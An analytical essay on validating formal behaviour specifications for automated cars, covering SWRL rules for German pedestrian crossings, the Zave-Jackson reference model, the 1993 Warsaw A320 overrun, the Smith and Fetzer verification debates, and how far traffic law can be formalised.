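Salem and colleagues also record their assumptions. One is that the road is in a town or village, since German law allows pedestrian crossings only there. Another is that someone close to a crossing wants to cross. Section 26 doesn't mention closeness; the team substituted it for a vaguer legal condition. They call this assumption sensible for these two scenarios but expect they would have to revisit it for a larger set. They don't claim that formalising the result guarantees legal compliance.

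### The four printed rules

The team wrote its rules in SWRL, a language that adds if-then rules to OWL. As Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues (2004), in *SWRL*, explain, such a rule means that whenever its conditions hold, its conclusion must hold too. The paper prints four of the rules, which come to this in simplified form:

1. lines in the zone two ahead → lines detected
2. lines detected ∧ blue sign detected ∧ car near crossing → valid crossing
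3. valid crossing ∧ pedestrian near crossing → intention to cross
4. intention to cross → keep lane and stop

Under the first rule, if the lines of a crossing lie in the zone two ahead of the car, the car has detected them. The second rule uses three facts to establish that there is a valid crossing. If there is also a person near the crossing, the third rule establishes that this person intends to cross. The fourth rule then instructs the car to stop.

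These rules omit parts of section 26. They leave out the duty to approach at moderate speed, because the list of manoeuvres includes stopping and following the desired speed but nothing in between. The paper's classes for the example include a pedestrian but no wheelchair user, though an engineer could enter a wheelchair user as a pedestrian. The rules also omit the bans on overtaking at crossings and on driving onto a crossing when stalled traffic would leave the vehicle standing on it, but neither scenario needs these bans.

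The second rule requires both the lines and the blue sign. This is stricter than the written analysis, in which the lines mark the crossing and the sign is only a further indication. In many places the sign may not be there. The Bundesrat's *Zwölfte Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Änderung der Allgemeinen Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2025), a revision of the guideline that the government sent to the upper house of parliament, treats the sign as usually dispensable on approaches where drivers must give way anyway. On such a road, a car following rule 2 would not recognise the crossing and would have no instruction to stop, even for a pedestrian standing right beside it. One of the unprinted rules may cover this case. If not, the gap is a second specification insufficiency of the same kind as the one the team found.

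### Scenarios A and B

In both scenarios the car enters a T-junction from the left and approaches a crossing that has the lines and the blue sign. A pedestrian is about to cross the road.

In scenario A the pedestrian stands in the zone next to the crossing and is about to walk straight onto it. All four rules apply in turn. The reasoner infers that stopping is the only manoeuvre that complies with the specification, as the legal analysis requires.

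In scenario B the pedestrian stands on the pavement between the car and the crossing, and crosses the road there instead of on the marked lines. That zone doesn't count as near the crossing, so rule 3 doesn't apply and the reasoner doesn't infer that the pedestrian intends to cross. Rule 4, which depends on that inference, doesn't apply either. The reasoner infers instead that the car should keep its lane and follow its desired speed. The car collides with the pedestrian, who is closer to it than the pedestrian it stops for in scenario A.

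No contradiction arises. In SWRL, as Horrocks and colleagues define it, a rule is satisfied when its conditions are false, so an interpretation in which the pedestrian isn't near the crossing satisfies rules 3 and 4 whatever the car does. The four printed rules can't contradict one another in any scenario, because none of them contains a "not". They are all true in an interpretation where every fact and manoeuvre applies at once, even if the car then both stops and keeps its speed. As with the traffic-light rules, a contradiction would be possible only if someone declared the two manoeuvres incompatible. Even that would not help in scenario B, because the reasoner infers only one of them. The collision causes no contradiction either, presumably because no axiom forbids collisions.

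None of the four printed rules contains the instruction to keep the desired speed, so its source is also unclear. SWRL can't express the obvious candidate, "if there is no sign that anyone wants to cross, keep going", because it shares OWL's open-world assumption. *A Non-Monotonic Expressiveness Extension on the Semantic Web Rule Language* (Alcaraz Calero, Muñoz Ortega and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar example, in which an office wants to forward Bob's calls to his mobile phone whenever there is no sign of him in his room.

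Salem and colleagues label the printed rules a subset, so something they didn't print must produce the instruction. It could be a rule triggered by an explicit statement that the pedestrian is elsewhere, or a default that the engineers apply outside the reasoner. It can't be a rule that always permits the car to keep its speed, because the reasoner would then have permitted this in scenario A too.

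With only the four printed rules, the reasoner would infer no manoeuvre in scenario B. This would still be a gap in the specification, but it would be easier to notice than an instruction to keep going, which looks like a normal answer. The paper gives a missing manoeuvre as an example of what a safety analysis can uncover.

### Where the fault came from

The written legal analysis, the source of the rules, required the car to stop in both scenarios. It describes the pedestrian as near the crossing in both, but the rules treat the pedestrian as near only in scenario A. The meaning of "near" therefore changed between the legal text and the grid of zones. The paper doesn't discuss this mismatch. It attributes the collision to the assumption that a pedestrian's position reveals an intention to cross, but the car would have stopped if the rules had applied that assumption as the legal analysis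 states it.

An engineer could have caught the fault without any legal judgement by writing down the expected answers from the legal analysis (stop in A, stop in B) and comparing them with the reasoner's output. By Pezzè and Young's definition, this is verification, because it compares two descriptions. The example therefore supports the claim that a consistent specification can prescribe the wrong behaviour, but it is weaker support for the claim that finding such faults takes experts. Stronger support would require a case in which the legal analysis itself was wrong.

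The analysis of scenario B may be such a case. Section 25 of the regulation, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires pedestrians who cross at a junction always to use the pedestrian crossing if there is one. The pedestrian in scenario B is at a junction but doesn't use the crossing. Section 26 protects people who recognisably want to use the crossing, so it arguably gives this pedestrian no priority.

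None of this permits the car to hit anyone. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* cites section 1 of the regulation, which requires everyone on the road to behave carefully and considerately. Section 3 requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they don't endanger children or older people. Neither provision was among the sources for the example. So the car should probably stop in scenario B, but perhaps for a different legal reason from the one recorded. That would be a problem for the method, because its main purpose is to trace each behaviour to its source.

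### The repair and its cost

To repair the specification, Salem and colleagues removed the pedestrian's exact location from the condition. The reasoner now infers an intention to cross from a pedestrian's presence at any position, which leads to a stop in both scenarios. They present the new version in a Causal Behavior Graph, a simplified diagram of facts and rules that they use in discussions with lawyers.

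The paper also notes a drawback: the car now stops for every pedestrian standing on the pavement near a crossing. Many of these people don't want to cross and may be waiting for a bus or talking to a neighbour. The table compares the two versions in four situations, of which the paper evaluates only the first two.

| Person on the pavement | Suitable behaviour | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|
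| At the crossing, about to cross (A) | stop | stop | stop |
| Between car and crossing, about to cross (B) | stop | keep speed | stop |
| At the crossing, waiting for a bus | drive on with care | stop | stop |
| Between car and crossing, waiting for a bus | drive on with care | keep speed | stop |

The original rules already stopped the car unnecessarily in the third situation. The repair fixed the second situation but also made the car stop unnecessarily in the fourth. Read literally, the rules would also keep the car stopped until the person left, because they specify no other way for the intention to cross to end. The car's passengers and the drivers behind it could reasonably object to these delays.

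A reasoner cannot help choose between the two versions, because both are consistent. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary stops are acceptable in exchange for not missing a person who steps out, and how much weight to give the passengers' time. That decision is part of validation, and it probably shows why validation needs people better than the collision does, since the collision was a plain mistake that nobody would defend.

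Salem and colleagues justify the repair as legally sensible because, they say, German courts have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross without using the marked lines. They cite a 2022 talk for this but name no decision, so a reader can't check how similar those cases were to scenario B, or whether they concerned the right to cross or only liability after an accident.

The paper acknowledges that the inference from presence to intention has become vaguer and needs more interpretation. It suggests adding the pedestrian's posture to the scenario. This would bring the rules closer to the word "recognisably" in section 26 and let the car pass someone sitting on a bench. It would also raise questions about which postures count and whether the car's sensors can tell them apart.

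### The strength of the evidence

Scenario B shows that consistency doesn't guarantee suitable behaviour. One counterexample is enough to establish this, even a small one constructed for the paper.

The claims about the method need more support than this example provides. Salem and colleagues conclude that writing down assumptions helps engineers find and deal with specification insufficiencies. They also argue that the fault would have been difficult to identify with a rival method, which traces requirements only at the level of features. Nobody tried the rival method on the same scenarios, so this argument is plausible but untested. The team also already had both scenarios when it carried out the legal analysis, so the example can't show how well the method would reveal a problem in a scenario that nobody had thought of.

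The team evaluated its own work. It drew up nine requirements for a behaviour specification from the literature and considered five of them met. It didn't test whether a specification can adapt to changing needs, and it left identifying the capabilities a vehicle requires to future work. It assessed alternative manoeuvres only qualitatively and worked at only one level of detail, without speeds or distances, so the example can't show whether a car told to stop has enough room to do so.

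Adaptability should be tested properly because the sources change. Section 25 required pedestrians to cross by the shortest route in its 2023 text, but only by a short route in its January 2026 text. An engineer who had encoded the earlier wording as a straight line across the road would have to find every rule that depends on it. The links from manoeuvres to knowledge sources should make this easier, but the example doesn't test them on such a change.

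The team considered the specification to be derived from the needs of relevant stakeholders, as required, which is generous. The paper acknowledges that a purely regulatory analysis leaves out some of those needs, and the consultations it describes were with legal experts and systems engineers, not passengers or pedestrians. One of the seven authors, Hans Steege, has a doctorate in law, so a specialist contributed to the legal part. But the paper doesn't report how many legal experts took part, what they were asked or whether they disagreed. No independent panel judged the rules before or after the repair, and there is no measure of how often two reviewers would reach the same verdict on a scenario.

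It is also unclear whether the approach scales. Engineers currently model each scenario by hand, and the reasoner can't detect a modelling mistake that causes no contradiction, such as a pedestrian in the wrong zone. It also derives redundant statements that a developer has to sort through. This is a minor nuisance with two scenarios, but a real specification would have to cover far more. Salem and colleagues accept that some insufficiencies would remain once the vehicles are in service, where monitoring might reveal them.

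## Why compliance with needs cannot be proved from the axioms alone

The crossing rules were one small example, and a more careful team might have written better ones. But no team could have shown by a consistency proof that its rules comply with stakeholder needs. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A proof of consistency depends only on the axioms.
2. Two specifications can each be consistent even though they prescribe incompatible behaviour.
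3. Whether a specification complies with stakeholder needs also depends on those needs and on the environment, which lie outside the axioms.

It follows that consistency doesn't establish compliance.

Suppose a consistent specification requires a car to keep to the right. It complies with what lawmakers and other drivers expect in Hamburg, but not in Hull. Its axioms are the same in both cities, so any procedure that takes only the axioms as input, such as a reasoner's consistency check, must return the same result in both. No such procedure can therefore determine whether the specification complies with stakeholder needs.

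By definition, a consistency proof depends only on the axioms. Any scenario or list of concerns that engineers add to the check is a further input, which may be wrong about the outside world.

The premise about incompatible specifications allows both to meet the needs. One specification might send an idle lift to the ground floor and another to the top, and the people in the building might be happy with either. The argument requires only one pair in which one specification meets the needs and the other doesn't, and the example of the two sides of the road provides it.

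Compliance with some needs can be proved from the axioms alone, but few of the needs of passengers and pedestrians are of this kind. A regulator may need a rulebook that doesn't contradict itself, and a consistency proof shows that this need is met. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) gives two other cases in which engineers can establish rigorously that the requirements are right. One is a requirement that is true by logic alone, which every system meets. The other is a purely mathematical function, such as the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, which is the same wherever the system is used.

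### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

Needs and the environment enter the argument in different ways. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the difference in the 1990s, and in 2000 they condensed it into a reference model with Carl and Elsa Gunter. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, writes that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing". The reference model has three kinds of statement:

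- W, the domain assumptions, describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, describes what the machine does at its boundary with the environment.
- R, the requirement, describes what should be true in the environment once the machine is there.

The engineer's task is to show that

W, S ⊨ R

which means that R is true in every interpretation that makes W and S true. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of W and compares the statements to grammatical moods. R expresses a wish, while W claims to state a fact.

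Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers care where the car stops, but the control computer can only switch the motor and read the sensors. Two facts about the equipment connect these actions to the car's position. The sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. When the motor is switched off, a rising car travels another 8 inches.

Suppose S requires the computer to run the motor upwards and switch it off as soon as the sensor at the requested floor comes on. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels 8 more inches, so it stops a quarter of an inch too low. If R allows a step of half an inch, W and S entail R. If the brake then wears and the car travels 10 inches instead, it stops 1.75 inches above the floor, where someone may trip, although the computer has followed S exactly. The proof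 is still correct, but its premise that the car travels 8 inches is now false.

A reasoner can prove the entailment. It should also check that W and S are consistent with each other, because contradictory premises entail every requirement. Engineers can check on paper that S mentions only things the machine can sense or control. Jackson describes a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but ordinary lift equipment can't tell which passenger pressed the button, so no program can meet it.

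Somebody has to observe whether a rising car really travels 8 inches. Jackson recommends careful study and discussion with domain experts, and *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, likewise finds that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge. The task is difficult because W must describe the environment after the machine arrives, and the machine may change it. Jackson mentions traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict. For example, pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may begin to step out in front of them.

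The words in the formulas also need a link to the world. Zave and Jackson call this link a designation, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. Finally, R itself has to match the needs. For example, a half-inch step may suit most passengers but still stop a wheelchair. The reference model helps engineers separate these questions, but *the engineering roles of requirements and specification* points out that it doesn't explain how to use the separation to assure that a system is valid.

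### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One passenger and one of the two pilots died.

After touchdown an airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, with reverse thrust from the engines, and with ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reverse thrust can be disastrous in flight, so the A320 released them only when its sensors indicated that it had landed:

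| Device | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | both main shock absorbers compressed, or wheels on both main landing gears turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | both main shock absorbers compressed |

Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The pilots could not override these conditions. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on how fast the wheels were turning.

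In the reference model, the table is part of S. R is roughly that the spoilers and reverse thrust work promptly after touchdown and never in the air. R follows from S only if W includes the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon compresses both shock absorbers.

The crew expected wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and came in fast. They banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the runway. The recorder registered the left gear touching down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust began to work only then, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds after that. The remaining 1,275 metres of wet runway were not enough to stop the aircraft, and it ran off the end at 72 knots.

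Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that when the nose wheel touched, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings still carried about 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 2 × 6.3 = 12.6 tonnes, so they could not both have been compressed at that speed even with the wings level. With so little weight on them, the tyres also slid over the water instead of spinning up. The same lift and water also prevented the spoilers' alternative condition, an apparent backup, from being met.

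The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, so the system presumably did what its designers had specified. A proof that it met S would not have revealed the problem, which lay in W.

The accident had other causes too. *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control* (Ladkin, 1996) quotes the official finding in full. The finding names the crew's decisions as the cause, and adds that design features limited the use of the brakes and that the manual gave too little information about longer landing distances. Ladkin had suggested soon after the accident that the requirements specification might have been at fault.

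Leyman calculates that the aircraft would have stopped after 2,510 of the 2,830 metres available if braking had begun at once. But according to his table, this figure also assumes that the tyres did not slide on the water. With only the delay removed, the distance is 2,745 metres, which leaves a margin of 85 metres. A normal approach speed would also have kept the aircraft on the runway, and Leyman declines to single out one cause. He describes the analysis as independent of Airbus, but he had worked on the A320's landing gear, so he wasn't disinterested.

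Part of the dispute is over which statements about pilots belong in W. Leyman estimates that the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. When wind shear was likely, Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left a margin of only 3 knots. The Warsaw crew were 29 knots above the normal speed at a height of 50 feet, and their tailwind was over the permitted 10 knots.

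The safety specialist Peter Mellor argued that a system has a design fault if it behaves undesirably. Leyman replied that designers can't allow for every misuse. The braking axioms can't settle their disagreement, because it is about how much pilot error the people on board need the aircraft to tolerate.

### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

In October 1960, radar at the American missile-warning station in Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon, and the station reported a large Soviet attack. The people assessing the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody fired back. Smith (1985) wrote in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof of the warning program's correctness would have prevented the alarm.

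A correctness proof shows that any system that obeys a program will satisfy the program's specification. Smith pointed out that the program and the specification are both descriptions written by people, and proposed calling the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers whose product is a given number C. When C is 14, the author wants 2 and 7, but a program that answers 1 and 14 can be proved to meet the specification. If the author then forbids the number 1, a program that answers −1 and −14 can be proved to meet the new version.

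Smith was more worried that the program and the specification both rely on the same simplified picture of the world. If that picture omits the moon, both descriptions omit it too, and they can still agree perfectly. A consistency proof for a behaviour specification establishes even less than the proofs Smith criticised, because it compares one description only with itself.

Smith saw some value in such proofs, because trying to construct one forces people to state their assumptions and often exposes bugs. But Smith also claimed that all abstraction does some "violence" to its subject. Ladkin replies, convincingly, that "The jacket is red" is no less true for leaving out the jacket's size. Ladkin adds that if engineers knew the world only through simplified pictures, they could never tell whether a picture was any good, which validation requires them to do. Even so, a true description can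 mislead someone who acts on it. The strong radar echo in 1960, for example, was real but misleading. Ladkin agrees with Smith that requirements are the logical weak point.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that proofs can apply to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs running on physical machines. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

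Ten verification researchers responded in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) that nobody in their field promised an absolute guarantee. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare did hold the view he had criticised. Hoare had written that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

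The logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence when he described the quarrel in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). A reader pointed out that the quotation lacked the words "in any given environment". These words matter a great deal because they make Hoare's claim depend on W.

Barwise himself regarded program verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a mathematical description of a computer is informative about the real computer to the extent that the description fits. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, similarly holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions have all been verified, still test it, partly to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

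Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Every program provably meets any specification that is true by logic alone.

These replies seem sufficient against Fetzer, but they don't help much with roads. Fetzer was concerned with the gap between a program and the computer that runs it. As Jackson observes, engineers build computers carefully so that the formal description in the manual can be relied on. A formal description of pedestrians can't be relied on in the same way, because pedestrians aren't built to match it. Barwise distinguishes the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which also requires a description of the environment and the users. He writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

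Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

### Writing the needs as a second theory

A defender of proof can accept all this and suggest that engineers write down the needs as well. Let N be a second theory that states in logic what the stakeholders need. A reasoner can then try to prove

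W, S ⊨ N

and if it succeeds, compliance seems to have become a theorem.

Such a proof could be very useful. It would have failed for the original crossing rules even if N had contained only the sentence "the car never hits a pedestrian". But a car that never leaves the garage satisfies that sentence, so N must also require that passengers reach their destinations, and then limit how long they wait on the way. N is another set of axioms, so the Hamburg and Hull argument applies to it too. Even with a proof that the specification complies with N, people still have to judge whether N expresses the needs.

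This can still be progress if N is easier to get right than S. A reviewer can think through one sentence about collisions more thoroughly than dozens of rules about signs, zones and manoeuvres. The needs may also be easier to judge in another form, such as examples.

It also helps if different people write the two theories. An engineer who misunderstands a traffic law and writes both S and N will probably put the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed. The theories can also easily lose their independence later. Smith notes that when a program and its specification disagree, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and that people usually adjust both until they match. If a team keeps editing N until the proof succeeds, N is no longer much of a check on S.

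*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that a second description exposed a fault in a specification GPT-4 had written for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated comparison with examples of correct and altered outputs revealed the gap. The examples covered far less than the specification, but it is easy to see that [2, 3] is the right answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

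Lahiri also describes a study in which 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. The share of correct judgements rose from 40% to 84% when the developers could approve or reject generated examples of this kind. These were short programming tasks, so the figures may not carry over to traffic rules.

### Where the regress ends

Lahiri writes that there is no authority on a specification's correctness "other than the user". A sceptic could demand a third theory to check N, then a fourth to check the third. If each theory had to be proved compliant with the next, this regress would never end, because every proof starts from a theory that it doesn't justify.

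Mathematics doesn't meet that standard either. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open their critique of program verification by quoting the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asks how anyone could show that a precise definition of logical correctness is the same as a vague feeling for it, and concludes that "intuition is the final authority". Barwise points out that people wrote good proofs for thousands of years before logicians defined formal ones, and that a formal definition is only a mathematical description of that practice. No formal proof can establish that the description fits, yet mathematicians have good reasons to use it.

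The regress can therefore end without a further proof, but differently for W and N. A domain assumption can be checked against measurements. Somebody can ride the lift with a tape measure, or record how quickly the wheels spin up on a flooded runway. The measurements may be wrong or out of date, but more measurements can correct them.

The last step in validating a need is for the people who have it to recognise it in what the engineers wrote. This is fairly simple when one programmer wants a list without duplicates, but harder when many people are involved. Smith illustrates the difficulty with a chain of command. The people want peace, which the president takes to mean a strong defence. The defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and at the end of the chain a technician writes a program that reacts to the difference between two volts and four. Smith asks whose intention counts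 when someone calls that program correct. For a car at a crossing, the pedestrians' intentions have to count, though most of them will never see the specification.

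## Why stakeholder needs can be formalised only in part

Logic can express only some of what pedestrians and other stakeholders want from a car. Engineers therefore often settle for partial formalisation, in which they express the precise part of a need in logic and leave the rest to human judgement. How much they leave depends on why the need is hard to express. More work can overcome some of the obstacles, but lawmakers created others on purpose.

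### Vague terms

The German road traffic regulation allows drivers to overtake only if they are travelling substantially faster than the vehicle they are passing. An advantage of 1 km/h is clearly too small and one of 50 km/h is clearly enough, but nothing about the two vehicles determines where the limit lies. *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) defines a term as vague if there is at least one case in which nobody can tell exactly whether it applies, even with perfect information. "Substantially faster" is vague in this sense, so measuring speed more accurately doesn't settle the borderline cases.

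Courts can make a legal term more precise, but only for one type of case at a time. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, report that a German court required lorries to be at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle they overtake. They found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. Engineers who can't wait for a ruling have to choose a number themselves.

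Two teams may formalise the same rule differently. Drivers on German motorways must not pass other vehicles on the right, except in dense traffic. Esterle and colleagues point out that there is no density value an automated vehicle could use. In their tests, they counted traffic as dense if at least eight other road users were within 20 metres. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, instead treated a car as part of a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane were doing no more than 60 km/h. Other vehicles could then pass it on the right if they were less than 20 km/h faster.

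Suppose a driver in the right lane, travelling at 60 km/h, passes the last car in a line of ten moving at 50 km/h, and only five vehicles are within 20 metres. Esterle's and Maierhofer's teams both formalised the same law precisely, but Esterle's version forbids this manoeuvre and Maierhofer's permits it.

Lawmakers have reasons to avoid exact numbers. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) write in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that legal drafters deliberately choose terms like "reasonable distance" and "due care" so that a rule can be interpreted to suit the circumstances. Maierhofer and colleagues add that courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. A witness may be sure that one car was much too close to another without knowing the distance in metres. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that exact rules make sense for automated vehicles because these vehicles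 record their surroundings. This answers the problem of evidence but not the need for flexibility, because a distance that is reasonable on a dry road is too short on ice.

### Open texture

A term can also be clear in every case met so far and unclear in a new one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in the 1940s, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. Hart's best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee.

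Section 26 of the German regulation, which gives priority at pedestrian crossings to people on foot or in wheelchairs, could raise the same difficulty. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at the crossing. The wording seems to exclude it, but the drafters probably didn't consider whether it should. Engineers can add a rule for delivery robots once they know about them, but not for new kinds of road user that nobody has foreseen. More work therefore reduces open texture only for a while. Papers on traffic rules often use the term for ordinary vagueness as well, which obscures the difference between the two.

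### Exceptions that nobody can list in advance

Some exceptions are easy to list. The ban on passing on the right has exceptions for built-up areas, acceleration lanes, lanes that branch off, and a few other situations. Esterle and colleagues add each exception to the condition of the rule, for example "and not in an acceleration lane", which is tedious but works.

Other exceptions come to light only when a case reaches court. Zin and colleagues collected twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. For example, drivers must not let their load stick out over a solid centre line, but a properly stowed load may do so if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. Another rule forbids drivers from crossing the line to identify an offender whose offence did no harm, a situation a drafter probably wouldn't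 think of in advance. One rule says only that a driver may cross the line "in exceptional cases", which leaves the list of exceptions open.

Classical logic is awkward for such rules because a new fact can never cancel a conclusion that already follows. Lawyers reason defeasibly, which means they apply a rule until they learn of an exception that defeats it. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, use a defeasible logic of obligations and permissions for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Such a logic lets engineers add an exception without rewriting the main rule, but someone still has to think of the exception.

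### Tacit expectations and changing needs

*Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) uses "rules of the road" to cover traffic law, informal rules and cultural expectations of reasonable driving. Many of these rules and expectations are not written down. Esterle and colleagues applied their formal rules to recordings of dense traffic in Germany and China and found that, in both countries, about one in four lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind.

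This might just be bad driving, or drivers in dense traffic might expect others to squeeze in and be willing to make room for them. In that case, a car that waits for the full distance would obey the rule but annoy the drivers behind it. The recordings can't show which explanation is right. Interviews and observation can uncover such expectations, so more work does help here, although people rarely mention what they take for granted.

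Needs also change after engineers have written them down. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, note that revised laws take effect on particular dates and that speed limits differ between cities, which makes hand-written logical rules laborious to maintain. They trained a system based on a language model to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law with the road situations they apply to. It found 95% of the correct matches, but about a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. A tool like this could help a team find the rules affected by an amendment, if somebody checks the results.

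### The 111 motorway rules

The study by Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center gives the clearest figures on how much of a traffic code can be expressed in logic. Together with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, they formalised the German rules that matter for motorway driving. Lawyers first clarified the terms. The engineers then put basic terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of" into an ontology, used these to define more complex terms, and wrote the rules in the same language.

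They identified over 160 relevant rules:

| Type of rule | Share of relevant rules |
|---|---|
| Formalised as a rule of behaviour (111 rules) | 69% |
| Defines a term | 26% |
| Explains something | 4% |
| Sets a priority | the remaining 1% or so |

About 69 of the 111 formalised rules (62%) were complete. The others depended on terms that the team had defined only in part or not at all.

The rules required more than 600 terms. The team classed half of these as observable, meaning it assumed the car's sensors and software could recognise them. It built the other half from simpler terms. Fewer than 60 of the built terms lacked a complete definition, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. These incompletely defined terms made up less than a tenth of the vocabulary but left 38% of the rules incomplete, presumably because many rules use the same ones.

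The law's vagueness accounts for only about 30 of the incomplete terms. Some of the others may just need more work. For instance, the team could only partly define a car's shortest stopping distance, which depends on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature.

These results are encouraging, but a rule counts as "complete" even if it relies on the assumption that the car can recognise every vehicle. Westhofen and colleagues warn that an engineer might train the recognition software only on vehicles with wheels, while a lawyer's concept of a vehicle is broader. Motorways are also a favourable case because they have no pedestrian crossings. The team created simulated scenarios for only 26 of the rules, and they report no comparison with the verdicts of independent lawyers.

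### The safe-distance rule and the word "generally"

Section 4 of the German regulation requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. But the rule applies only "generally". The lawyers in the study could break "far enough" down into braking distance, speed and reaction time, but they couldn't break down "generally" because nobody can list all the exceptions. They knew of some, such as vehicles in a convoy and vehicles moving off after waiting in traffic.

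Westhofen and colleagues therefore gave "generally" two definitions:

- generallyₙ: neither vehicle belongs to a convoy;
- generallyₛ: neither vehicle belongs to a convoy, and the speed is above 10 m/s (36 km/h).

The condition generallyₙ is necessary, so it holds whenever the distance rule really applies. The condition generallyₛ is meant to be sufficient, so that the distance rule really applies whenever it holds. Each is part of a different version of the rule, which in simplified notation are:

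compliance: ∀f₁ ∀f₂ [ Preceding(f₁, f₂) ∧ generallyₙ(f₁, f₂) → EnoughDistance(f₁, f₂) ]

violation: ∃f₁ ∃f₂ [ Preceding(f₁, f₂) ∧ generallyₛ(f₁, f₂) ∧ ¬EnoughDistance(f₁, f₂) ]

If the compliance formula is true, the vehicles have certainly obeyed the rule. If the violation formula is true, somebody has certainly broken it. Sometimes neither is true, as the table shows for two cars that are too close together:

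| Situation | Compliance formula | Violation formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a convoy | true | false | compliant |
| Not in a convoy, 25 km/h | false | false | a person decides |
| Not in a convoy, 100 km/h | false | true | violation |

At 25 km/h the cars might be moving off in a queue, which would excuse them, or one driver might be tailgating. The formulas do not determine which is true, so the case goes to someone who can look at the circumstances.

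A reasoner can check the two definitions against each other, because generallyₛ must entail generallyₙ. If an engineer mistakenly leaves the convoy out of generallyₛ, a convoy at 100 km/h will satisfy generallyₛ but not generallyₙ, and the reasoner can find this case.

It can't find an exception that is missing from both. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h is too close to the one ahead only because that car has just cut in. The violation formula immediately counts this as a violation. Maierhofer and colleagues, who formalised the same section, give the following driver three seconds to restore the distance. Westhofen and colleagues describe their condition as partial, so their full version may cover this case. Still, a violation formula is safe only if its condition rules out every exception, and the word "generally" is in the law because nobody can list them all. Engineers can make the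 condition stricter to reduce this risk, but people will then have to judge more cases.

### The congruence problem

Westhofen and colleagues use the term "congruence problem" for the task of making a system interpret traffic rules as legal experts do. Ideally, the system would judge a scenario compliant if and only if a legal expert would, and likewise for violations.

Their definition starts from individual words. Each party, such as a lawyer or an engineer, has a set of symbols S, a set of things R that symbols can refer to, and a function C that assigns to each symbol the things it covers. The lawyer's C("vehicle") is the set of everything the lawyer would call a vehicle. Two parties with at least one symbol in common are congruent if

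C₁(s) = C₂(s) for every s ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂

In other words, every word that both parties use must cover exactly the same things for both of them.

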